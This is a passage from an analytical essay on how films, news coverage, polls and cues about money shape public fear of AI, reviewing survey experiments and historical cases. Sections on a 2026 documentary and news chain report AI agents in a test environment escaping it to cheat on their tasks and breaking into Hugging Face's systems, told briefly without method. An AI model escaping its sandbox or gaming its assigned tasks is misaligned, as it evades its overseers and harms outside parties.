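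People can use an image from a film without believing it. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), whose work Pintér also reviews, ran 20 British focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about technologies such as genetically modified crops and stem cells. Participants often brought up science fiction, but frequently as a joke, a criticism, or shorthand for a conviction they already held. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* similarly describes a growing number of studies in which audiences knew that fiction was fiction and used it critically.

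The 2020 survey supports this reading. People who described AI as out of control or catastrophic scored 0.26 points lower on a five-point scale of support for AI than otherwise similar people who did not. For people who mentioned science fiction, the difference was 0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero. So the truck driver who cites *The Terminator* may be using the film to express a worry that came from somewhere else.

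### The killer robot experiment

Young and Carpenter ran the best-known test of whether film imagery changes people's views on a policy. They studied views on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human making the decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public.

In the 2013 survey, a representative sample of 1,000 Americans reported which of a list of hit films and franchises they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have films in mind when they reached the weapons questions, and half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also compared answers to questions that called the weapons "killer robots" with answers to questions that did not.

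The label made no difference, and the order of the questions had no effect in the sample as a whole. In a separate post on the survey data, Carpenter reports that support for a ban campaign was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". When people explained their opposition in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

The one exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was even stronger if they answered the film questions first. This held only for the most devoted fans. According to Pintér's summary, fans of frightening series such as *Terminator* were also more likely to oppose the weapons than fans of the hopeful *Star Trek*.

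These results count against the idea of ready examples, at least for most people, because neither the label nor a list of films changed their views. The results fit synthetic experience better, since the effect appeared only among people deeply immersed in the genre. The survey set the order of the questions, so it is reasonable to think that being reminded of films caused the fans' extra opposition. But the effect appeared in a small group and not in the whole sample, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

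The experiment also has limits that the paper understates when it concludes that pop culture may have little effect on most people's views. With 500 people in each half, the survey could easily miss a difference of less than about six percentage points. More importantly, a label tests the effect of one more reminder, not the effect of the films themselves. An American who has known *The Terminator* since childhood may need no prompting to think of it. If films had raised everyone's opposition years earlier, the survey would have produced the same result.

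Changing the substance of a message about AI seems to affect people's views more than using a frightening name. In Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that support for autonomous weapons rose when a survey presented them as more necessary. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that describing AI in human-like terms had negligible immediate effects, but reading about AI's risks shifted people's views.

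### Why fans are more afraid in one survey and keener in the next

Most of the other evidence compares people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, and the results conflict. In Liang and Lee's 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans, also covered in Pintér's review, people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after the researchers controlled for demographics. The relationship was moderate.

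Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of a dozen robot films they had seen. Those who had seen more had less negative attitudes towards robots, even though about half the films had menacing ones. The correlation was −0.28, so film viewing accounted for about 8% of the variation in negative attitudes. Nearly half of the participants were attending a themed screening of *Blade Runner*, so the sample probably overrepresented people who already liked robots.

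The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors* (2020) also found more support for AI among frequent viewers of science fiction, 67% of whom wanted more done to develop it, compared with 55% of people who did not watch the genre. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating, given how badly AI behaves on screen.

None of these comparisons can show that films caused the attitudes, because people choose what they watch. Riek and her colleagues say that science-fiction fans are probably already interested in technology. People who already fear machines might also be drawn to films about them. Other traits can also produce a link between viewing and attitudes. In the 2020 survey, women were less supportive of AI than men. If men watch more science fiction, which seems likely, its viewers will look more supportive of AI even if films changed no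 one's mind.

Brewer and colleagues later analysed in more detail the March 2020 survey that produced the Delaware gap. Once they controlled for sex, education, income, politics, trust in scientists and similar factors, viewing no longer had a significant relationship with support for AI. Viewers were also no more likely than other people to describe AI as a danger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that films spread fear.

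In the autumn of 2020, 1,205 of the same people took a follow-up survey. This gave Brewer and colleagues a stronger test, which was whether the viewing people reported in March predicted how their attitudes had changed by autumn. Measuring change avoids much of the problem that fans start out with different views. On average, viewing predicted no change. The result is weaker evidence about films people saw long ago, because any effect from childhood would already be part of their attitudes in March.

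Behind that average, the relationship depended on what else people did. Let *N* be how often someone follows technology news and *T* how often they talk about technology with family, friends or co-workers, each running from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). The estimated change in later support for each step up in science-fiction viewing is then

0.02 + 0.06*N* − 0.09*T*

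on a scale where support runs from 0 to 4. For a person who follows the news nearly every day but rarely talks about technology, each step of viewing goes with a rise of 0.20. For one who talks about it nearly every day and ignores the news, it goes with a fall of 0.25. At the average values of *N* and *T*, it comes to about 0.01.

One possible reason is that news coverage of AI in 2020 was mostly positive and made the friendly machines in films seem more relevant, while conversations tended to bring up the frightening ones. This is a guess, and the three combined effects together explained less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. If the guess is right, the same films could have a different effect in 2026, when the news is worse.

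An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, Bingaman and colleagues (2021), did control what people saw. Participants read a passage presenting AI either as progress or as a Pandora's box, and some also saw pictures of helpful robots or of film villains such as Skynet and Ultron. Support for AI was highest among people who got the hopeful text with the friendly pictures, and lowest among those who got the worrying text with the villains. So film images can affect attitudes to a policy when they accompany an argument with the same message. But a still picture next to a paragraph is very different from a two-hour film, and attitudes measured minutes later may not last.

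Studies that use whole films are rare, and some lack a proper comparison. In one that Pintér describes, 128 engineering students watched science-fiction films and read an article about humans and robots, and nearly half then thought a technological takeover was realistic. Nobody had asked them beforehand, so the films may not have changed their views. Overall, Pintér concludes that people use science fiction as a frame of reference for thinking about AI, that its effects depend heavily on context, and that the field lacks experiments and long-term studies. The evidence that films supply images of AI is therefore reasonably good. The evidence that they raise the general level of fear is weak and contradictory, and the evidence that they change what most people want from government is weaker still.

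### When a film makes the danger easier to dismiss

Film imagery can also make people worry less, by giving them a reason not to take AI seriously. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a study of AI in health care, describes a focus group participant who had first come across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and took it to be "a fantasy world".

People can also use the association to dismiss someone else's worry. Jenny Kitzinger, a British media researcher, called this the "sci-fi alibi" in 2010, after interviewing scientists and policymakers and studying documents and media coverage. When the public objected to a new technology, scientists could blame films instead of answering the objection. According to Pintér, Kitzinger added that scientists treated fiction as a harmful influence on the public but a welcome inspiration for themselves. In the killer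 robot experiment, people who opposed the weapons mostly gave reasons that had nothing to do with films, so dismissing their opposition as *Terminator* panic would have been mistaken in most cases.

A danger's resemblance to a film is very weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Screenwriters pick scenarios because they are exciting, and exciting scenarios can be likely or unlikely. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, so a danger that appears in fiction can turn out to be real. But watching Skynet destroy the world in the Terminator films is no evidence that anything similar will happen.

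It is unclear how many people film imagery reassures. Some British respondents may be an example, since they may have left AI off their lists of extinction risks for fear of looking silly, but Rethink Priorities offered this only as a possible explanation. In Bingaman's experiment, adding Skynet to a warning did not make the warning backfire, which is some evidence against a reassuring effect. However, the experiment measured support for AI, not whether people thought a catastrophe was possible. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same argument about loss of control, showing a random half a *Terminator* picture beside it, and then asking how likely the danger is and how sensible the person making the argument seems.

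### Presidents who watched films

A film can affect policy if a powerful official sees it, even if it leaves most voters unmoved. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on its opening weekend in June 1983. In the film, a teenager uses a home computer and a telephone line to get into the military's system. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, Reagan described the plot at a meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether such a thing could happen. A week later, Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

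In September 1984, 15 months after the screening, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that made the security of government computers a national policy and gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in it. The next month, Congress passed the first federal law against computer crime. The House committee's report on the bill called *WarGames* a realistic picture of how a personal computer could dial into other machines.

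Work on computer security and computer crime had begun before *WarGames*. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned about such break-ins in 1967, and the film's writers consulted him. In 1977, Jimmy Carter signed a directive on protecting government communications and a senator proposed a federal computer-crime law. Florida passed its own in 1978, and the Defense Department set up a computer security centre at the NSA in 1981. Then, in the summer of 1983, the press reported that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. With that case in the news, Congress would probably have passed a law without the film. Reagan's directive is more likely to have been an effect of *WarGames*, because the film led him to ask about a weakness that Ware had described 16 years earlier.

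Reagan's question was also answerable, because Vessey's staff could check each step the film showed, from the telephone line to a weak password to the military computer. The directive and the law then dealt with break-ins, but not with the film's other danger, a machine that controls missiles and cannot tell a game from a war. A film may be more likely to change policy if officials can tell which step in its story needs fixing and have the means to fix it.

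The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is weaker. In the summer or autumn of 2023 he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which an AI called the Entity tricks a submarine crew into sinking their own vessel. Bruce Reed, a senior aide who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that, among many other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government.

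The White House was preparing the order before the film could have had much influence on it. It had published AI principles in 2022 and called in the heads of the leading companies in May 2023. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, it announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies and said an executive order was on the way. Biden had also seen fake AI images of himself and learned about voice cloning. Reed's remark suggests that the film added to an existing concern, and there is no sign that it changed the order's contents. Any influence it had on the order ended when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

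### Two films meant to change minds

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, is the best historical test of whether one film can change a country's opinions. About 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983, after weeks of argument about whether it would panic the public or turn people against nuclear weapons. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled people before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on nuclear policy.

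One possible reason is that most viewers already knew nuclear war would be terrible. Another is that the network followed the film with a studio debate in which Henry Kissinger and others argued about deterrence, so viewers heard the counterarguments the same evening. A third is that the film shows in detail what the bombs do to people but leaves unclear who fired first and gives little sense of how the war could have been prevented. A viewer could finish it wanting either more missiles or fewer.

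Reagan saw the film in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, which was already his policy. The film may have strengthened his resolve, but nobody can separate its effect from that of other influences. People sometimes credit it with his later arms-control treaty with the Soviet Union, but he had already proposed eliminating the class of missile covered by the treaty in 1981. In the same autumn that he saw the film, he was also briefed on US nuclear war plans and learned that a NATO exercise had alarmed Soviet leaders.

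*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) is the nearest thing to a *Day After* for AI, though its audience was far smaller at first. Its director, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father and asked AI's leading promoters and critics what world his child would live in. The film earned about $1.27 million from 786 US cinemas, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*. At around $12 a ticket, that is roughly 100,000 people, or one adult in 2,500, far too few to show up in a national poll. In September 2026 the film reached Netflix, where it could find a much larger audience. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group whose founders appear in the film, wrote in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that it hoped the film would help create "massive public pressure". The group gave no figures for any effect on viewers, and it seems no published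 study has measured one.

Polls from the autumn of 2026 cannot isolate the film's effect on public worry about AI. Quinnipiac released its figure of 73% about two weeks after the film arrived on Netflix, but Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) notes that AI-driven hacks and other incidents had also alarmed people since the film came out. A rise in worry over those months could be due to the incidents, the film or both.

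*The AI Doc* offers a different causal story from Hollywood's. Tristan Harris, one of its main interviewees, describes companies and countries in an arms race that leaves no time for guardrails. Critics disagree about how well viewers can follow this story. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* says that the film is driven more by anxiety than by technical rigour, and that it does not dig deeply into the forces behind AI. The linguist Emily Bender, who appears in the film, is harsher. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call it a vehicle for hype, both from people who predict doom and from people who predict paradise. If these critics are right, many viewers will have come away with stronger feelings but not much more understanding, though a survey could check that too.

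A newer documentary, *AI Gone Wild*, which Netflix released in October 2026, reconstructs a real cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out that July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The producers based the agents' behaviour on METR's report and used AI to generate their voices, according to *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*, an article on Netflix's own site (Pozirekides, 2026). The agents in the film escape to cheat on their assigned tasks, which is much closer to what specialists fear than a machine that hates people. But a viewer who hears them argue in human-sounding voices may remember them as a gang of villains. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who was interviewed in the film, complained that it distorted the attack and that its makers wanted to scare people (*Szef Hugging Face krytykuje dokument Netflixa*, Benchmark.pl,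 2026).

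## How news and public warnings move concern

Most people who know about the attack on Hugging Face probably heard of it from the news, months before Netflix released a film about it. A story like this loses detail at every stage between the event and a survey answer, and the explanation of how it happened tends to be lost early.

### From a break-in to a survey answer

The event had a long chain of causes. OpenAI set its agents tasks in a test environment. The agents looked for a way to cheat, escaped it and broke into another company's systems. Somebody could have intervened at several points, perhaps by cutting the test machines off from the internet or watching the agents more closely.

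A headline has room for about ten words. An invented but accurate one, "Rogue AI agents hack tech company", would tell readers who did what to whom, but not why the agents did it, who gave them the task or what failed to stop them. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites Johnson and Verdicchio's warning that debates about AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for that of the humans behind the harm. That mistake is easy to make when "AI agents" is the subject of the headline.

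A few weeks later, a woman who saw the headline may remember only that an AI got loose and hacked somebody. Like an image from a film, that memory can make a danger seem likelier because it comes to mind easily, even without an explanation of how the harm would happen. If a pollster then asks how concerned she is that AI could threaten human survival, she may say "very concerned". She may have good reasons for connecting a break-in to extinction, since an agent that escapes from a test is a small case of loss of control, but the pollster doesn't ask for them.

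It seems nobody has followed the same readers through all these stages. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* includes a quiz for people who read about AI catastrophes, whose questions include what "goal drift" means (an AI's objectives gradually moving away from their original purpose), how an AI might seek power, and what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is famous for. Researchers could repeat the quiz a month later to find out whether readers still remember the mechanism or only that a famous scientist was worried.

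### An accurate story with no mechanism

Journalists mostly report real incidents and real warnings, but an accurate story can still leave out how the harm would happen.

One widely seen warning came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reported that Coxon had worked at both companies on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from the same week, reported that Coxon had accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and that the warning had drawn 142 million views on X alone. It also reported that Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still worked there, had agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the odds of this happening within a decade at over 10%.

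The column tells readers how likely one specialist thinks the catastrophe is, and how soon it might come, but not how it would happen. It says some people fear that AI could "go rogue", without elaborating. It comes closest to a mechanism when it describes competition between the companies, which Senator Chris Murphy calls a "blind race to build a death machine first". Competition explains why the companies might be careless, but not how carelessness would kill anyone. The column mentions the Hugging Face attack only as an incident that had already rattled Washington, although METR's investigators had worked out its steps.

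The column is more specific about remedies. Representative Ted Lieu wanted a "kill switch" for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, and Senator Ted Cruz wanted guardrails. To choose among these, a reader would need some idea of what the AI would be doing that called for a remedy.

Blaming Axios for this would be unfair, because the column was about the politics of the warnings and its writers had about a day and a half of events to cover. A specialist's estimate is also evidence even without the reasoning behind it, as a doctor's prognosis is. But someone who had read only this column and told a pollster they were very concerned could explain their concern only by saying that the people who build AI are concerned too.

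### Early tests of single news items

In late 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory began testing how AI news affects its audience. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered the Observatory's usual question about likely causes of extinction and estimated the chance that AI would be the cause, both before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of participants moved AI up their list of likely causes or added it.

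In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, again on 50 people each, all in the United States. This time it also asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Concern rose after every item. The largest average increase, 1.5 points, came from *The Economist*'s "How to stop AI going rogue" and from a CNN item in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued for a pause. The smallest, 0.7 points, came from a Fox News video about the White House's response to concerns about AI.

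These tests are now mainly of historical interest, because their design inflates the effect. People who answer the same questions before and after a video about AI can guess what the researchers hope to see. If the video is about AI and extinction, they will also tend to write "AI" on a list of extinction risks, whether or not it worried them. Neither study had a comparison group that watched something else, which would have helped separate these effects from a real change of mind.

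The first study also counted people whose estimate fell as showing "no effect". People's guesses vary a little from one moment to the next, so some would have risen even if participants had read nothing. Counting only the increases inflates the share of people whose awareness increased, but does not affect the averages. Neither study checked whether the change lasted, though the Observatory noted that about half of such effects persisted in earlier research.

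The Observatory suggested that more trusted outlets had more influence, but with only 50 people per item, differences between outlets are uncertain. The Fox News video also raised the average extinction estimate by about eight points, roughly as much as *The Economist* did. Longer articles seemed to raise awareness in more people than short ones, but there were too few articles to tell whether this was because they had room to explain a mechanism or because their readers spent longer thinking about AI.

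### What frightening headlines do

Hoes and Gilardi ran a much better test in 2024, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Their three experiments included 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned people to see five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A comparison group saw no headlines. The headlines came from real news stories, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

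The table gives the main effects of the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone, so they corrected for multiple testing.

| What people rated | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | February | +0.28 | Yes |
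| The same | June | +0.25 | Yes |
| The same, on a scale of 1 to 10 | June | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | June | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| The same | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms, if they happened (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Just missed |
| The same | June | +0.11 | No |

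The headlines made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about 6 or 7% of the five-point scale's range. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from the harm AI already does, which critics of existential warnings had feared. Only the drop of 0.42 in May points towards distraction, and it did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger.

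In February, the headlines about existential risk also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, which the headlines were not about. This increase was nearly two thirds as large as the increase in ratings for catastrophe. The effect was weaker in June, so it may not be real. If it is, frightening news about AI makes people warier of AI in general, as one would expect if readers take in the alarm without taking in how the harm would happen.

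People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equal in impact if they happened. It's strange to rate biased software about as serious as a catastrophe for humanity. Perhaps people gave both high scores, and the scale left little room to show a difference. Or perhaps they had no clear idea of what "existential risk" meant, so they rated it as just another harm from AI.

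University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The word "automatically" matters because the experiments measured what individuals think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, points out that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, research money and regulators' attention. A committee that spends its week on either extinction or deepfakes has less time for the other, even though a voter can worry about both at once.

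News can also raise existential fear without containing a warning. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* found that people saw AI as more of an existential threat after learning about platforms where AI agents talk to each other without direct human involvement. The effect was strongest among heavy users of AI. Conversation between machines suggests that they might be planning something, but it doesn't explain how anybody would die.

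### The polls around September 2026

Experiments have measured how seeing five headlines in one sitting affects concern. In 2026 Americans saw months of headlines, first about AI agents breaking into outside systems and then about Coxon's resignation. This makes the year a natural test, though a messy one because few pollsters asked the same question before and after these events.

Two of the comparisons below use figures from different pollsters. On the pace of development, the May figure comes from YouGov (2026) and the October figure from AP-NORC, as reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). On the destruction of humanity, one figure comes from a YouGov survey for Yahoo News, cited by SmarterArticles, and the other from a Politico poll described in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

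| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Same pollster and question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 55% (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | Yes |
| AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction, unprompted | 24% (Existential Risk Observatory, December 2025) | 34% (Existential Risk Observatory, 2026) | Yes |
| AI is developing too fast | 71% (YouGov, May 2026) | 64% (AP-NORC, October 2026) | No |
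| AI could destroy humanity | 53% "somewhat" or "very" likely (Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025) | About two thirds see at least a "moderate" chance (Politico, September 2026) | No |

Answers to the harm-or-good question were "little changed", as Quinnipiac University put it. The earlier rise in this measure came before the March poll, and therefore before the attack on Hugging Face.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, less than two weeks after Coxon resigned. Concern also appeared to rise in Britain, where YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings.

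The two pollsters can both be right. YouGov asked, among other things, how serious the risks of AI are, and a story about rogue agents bears directly on that. Quinnipiac asked about people's daily lives, and an attack on a company that hosts AI models changes very little in most people's daily lives. Timing may matter too. If the share expecting more harm than good fell over the summer and recovered in September, Quinnipiac's two polls would have missed both changes.

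Unprompted mentions of AI as an extinction risk clearly rose, though the reservations about a small paid sample apply to the whole series. Answers about the pace of development show no increase, but the change of pollster could hide one. The figures on the destruction of humanity don't establish a trend either, because a person can see a "moderate" chance of something without thinking it likely. Quinnipiac's finding that 73% were concerned about human survival has no earlier figure to compare it with. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, which confirms that the fear was widespread but doesn't show that it was new.

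Much of the worry predated the resignation. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier.

Even a clear rise in concern in September would be hard to attribute to Coxon's resignation. Within days of it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading US companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Landymore notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. An election campaign was also under way. To find out who changed their mind, researchers need to question the same people repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in its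 February and March survey. Both rounds came before the resignation, so another round with the same questions could show whether worry rose more among people who followed the story than among those who missed it.

### Why alarm can feed on itself

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed an explanation of how such alarms grow. In an availability cascade, talk about a danger makes it easier to recall, so it seems more likely, and more people talk about it. Some join in because they assume that so many others must know something. Others join in, or keep their doubts to themselves, for the approval of those around them. Activists, journalists and politicians can deliberately speed up the process.

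One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a buried chemical dump. They argued that the alarm there in the late 1970s went beyond the evidence of harm to residents' health and helped produce the federal Superfund law on toxic waste sites in 1980.

September 2026 looks like a cascade in several ways. Members of Congress responded to Coxon within about a day and a half, and their responses became news. Pollsters then asked the public about the danger, and the answers also became news, often in stronger words than respondents had used. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) changed Quinnipiac's "concerned" to "fear". Landymore's headline called people "terrified", although the poll had asked how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Headlines did this before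 September too. In March, Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) changed "more harm than good" to a likelihood of harm. Readers of such headlines learn that most of their neighbours are frightened, which is the kind of information that keeps a cascade going.

If this was a cascade, concern should have risen most about the danger people kept hearing about, even among those who had learned nothing new about how it works. The rise in unprompted mentions of AI and the flat responses to the question about daily life fit that pattern, but they would also fit if millions of people had separately read about the break-ins and sensibly become more worried. A cascade should also make people express more concern when speaking to another person, which pollsters could test by randomly assigning respondents to a live interviewer or an anonymous online form. Evidence of a cascade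 would not show that the fear is mistaken, since true beliefs can spread in the same way.

### Why attention may fade anyway

Kuran and Sunstein explain how alarm builds. The economist Anthony Downs was more interested in how it ends. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) he described an issue-attention cycle with five stages:

1. The problem exists and worries specialists, but the public pays little attention.
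2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are confident that something can be done.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though more than before the alarm, and the agencies and programmes set up in the meantime usually carry on.

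On this account, September was the second stage. Before September, Kobe Yank-Jacobs had worried in a conversation on The Argument, a political magazine, that it might take a crisis to make AI salient to voters. In November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centred on existential risk had not produced sustained mobilisation. Downs would have expected both, because he held that specialists' warnings achieve little without a dramatic event and that the attention that follows does not last.

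Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, if the arrangements behind it benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold attention for long. Existential risk from AI meets the first two conditions, since nobody has suffered from it yet and 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. It may not meet the third, because new models and incidents keep arriving, and each could start the alarm again. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. That looks more like a second wave than a single cycle, though the question measures people's judgement of AI, not their attention to it.

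Downs's cycle predicts that attention will fall even if the danger stays the same. A poll that names the danger could miss this decline, because people might still say in 2027 that they are very concerned but no longer think of AI unless a pollster brings it up. The share of people who name AI without prompting is a better measure of attention. The cycle's last stage matters more for policy. If Downs was right, rules that governments write during the alarm will stay in force after it fades, including any that act on the wrong step.

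## What people infer from money and from who is warning them

People who cannot judge an AI system can look instead at who is paying for it and who is warning them about it. These facts are cues, easily noticed information that people use in place of knowledge of the subject. For example, a homeowner who knows nothing about boilers can use the fact that the man recommending a new one has an interest in the sale.

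### What the money seems to show

The world was on course to spend more than $2 trillion on AI in 2026, according to GZERO Media (2026). Many people will conclude that the technology must be powerful, since nobody would spend that much on something trivial. The inference is reasonable but weak. Spending shows what investors expect to earn, and many investors in British railways in the 1840s and fibre-optic cable in the 1990s lost enormous sums. A large expected profit also doesn't show that a technology is dangerous.

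People also infer that those who profit from AI will not restrain it. This is part of a causal story because it includes a culprit and a motive. The person who told Civiqs that companies were moving too fast "to chase profit" had identified both. Companies have a reason to be cautious, since a disaster could ruin them, but competition pushes them to take more risks.

People can also conclude that a warning from a company that sells AI is an advertisement, because "our product could end the world" implies that the product is extraordinarily capable. Suppose a company would issue a warning with probability *a* if its product were dangerous and *b* if it were harmless. Someone who hears the warning should multiply the odds of danger by *a*/*b*. If a warning is three times as likely when the product is dangerous, a listener who started at 10% should move to 25%. If the company would warn either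 way because warnings sell, *a*/*b* is 1 and the listener should stay at 10%. Believing that a warning is just marketing is therefore a reason to ignore it, not to conclude that AI is safe.

The belief that huge spending proves AI's power makes it more frightening, while the belief that warnings are advertising suggests that it is weaker than its makers claim. The same person can believe both. A Futurism article about AI polls describes AI as "dominating the economy" and later as "propped up by hype". David, who told the pollster he was very concerned, might say that companies wouldn't spend so much on something that didn't work, and then dismiss their talk of extinction as a sales pitch. Either belief could lead him to support regulation, to control a powerful technology or to punish a dishonest industry, but only the belief about spending gives him a reason to fear AI itself.

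### Distrust, unfairness and fear

Polls show that Americans distrust the companies that make and use AI. In a 2026 Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor, only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and Quinnipiac found similarly low trust in the leaders of AI companies. Few people expect ordinary workers to gain. Only 6% in the Bentley poll thought AI would increase the number of US jobs over the next decade. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,400 Californians by the advocacy group TechEquity, reported by Futurism, 59% said AI would most likely benefit the wealthiest households and corporations.

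None of these polls measured whether the money makes people afraid. They show that people distrust the companies, and other questions show that people worry about AI, but the link between the two is an inference. It could run the other way, since someone who already fears AI has a reason to distrust the people building it. To find out, a researcher could tell a randomly chosen half of a sample how much the companies are spending and who profits, then ask everyone how dangerous they think AI is.

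Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, have a broader explanation. They think most people see AI as one part of a "grievance complex", a set of social, technological and economic changes that make life more pressured and less secure, rather than as a problem in itself. Their evidence includes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Women and people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects than respondents in general. Other research shows that wealthier people trust institutions more and that poorer people more often feel aggrieved. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that these findings are connected, and that whether people welcome AI as part of the system depends on whether they think the system works for them or against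 them.

The suggestion is plausible, but the figures do not show that grievance causes the worry. People on lower incomes may worry more because they have smaller savings to live on if AI takes their jobs, which is a specific fear rather than a general resentment. GZERO Media describes a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which Americans and Canadians had the most negative views of AI's effect on society and Nigerians the most positive. If hardship alone turned people against AI, the order should be closer to the reverse. Grievance may instead depend on how people think they are doing compared with their neighbours or their parents, but that theory fits both the income figures and the differences between countries, so it is hard to test with either.

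If the grievance argument is right, some of the worry that pollsters record as fear of AI is really a judgement about who runs the economy. People with this worry would have someone to blame but no account of how AI could kill anyone. They might worry less if they expected a share of the gains, even if the technology became no safer.

### Voters who knew where the insurers stood

Judging a policy by who supports it can work very well. In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival measures to reform insurance, mainly car insurance. The measures were long and technical, and some conflicted. Insurers spent more than $65 million on the campaign, trial lawyers $15 million and consumer activists $2 million.

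| Proposition | Main backer | Some of what it proposed | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | Discounts for good drivers | 41% |
| 101 | One insurance company | A limit on the share of a payout that lawyers could take | 13% |
| 103 | Consumer activists | Discounts for good drivers and a ban on charging more in certain neighbourhoods | 51% |
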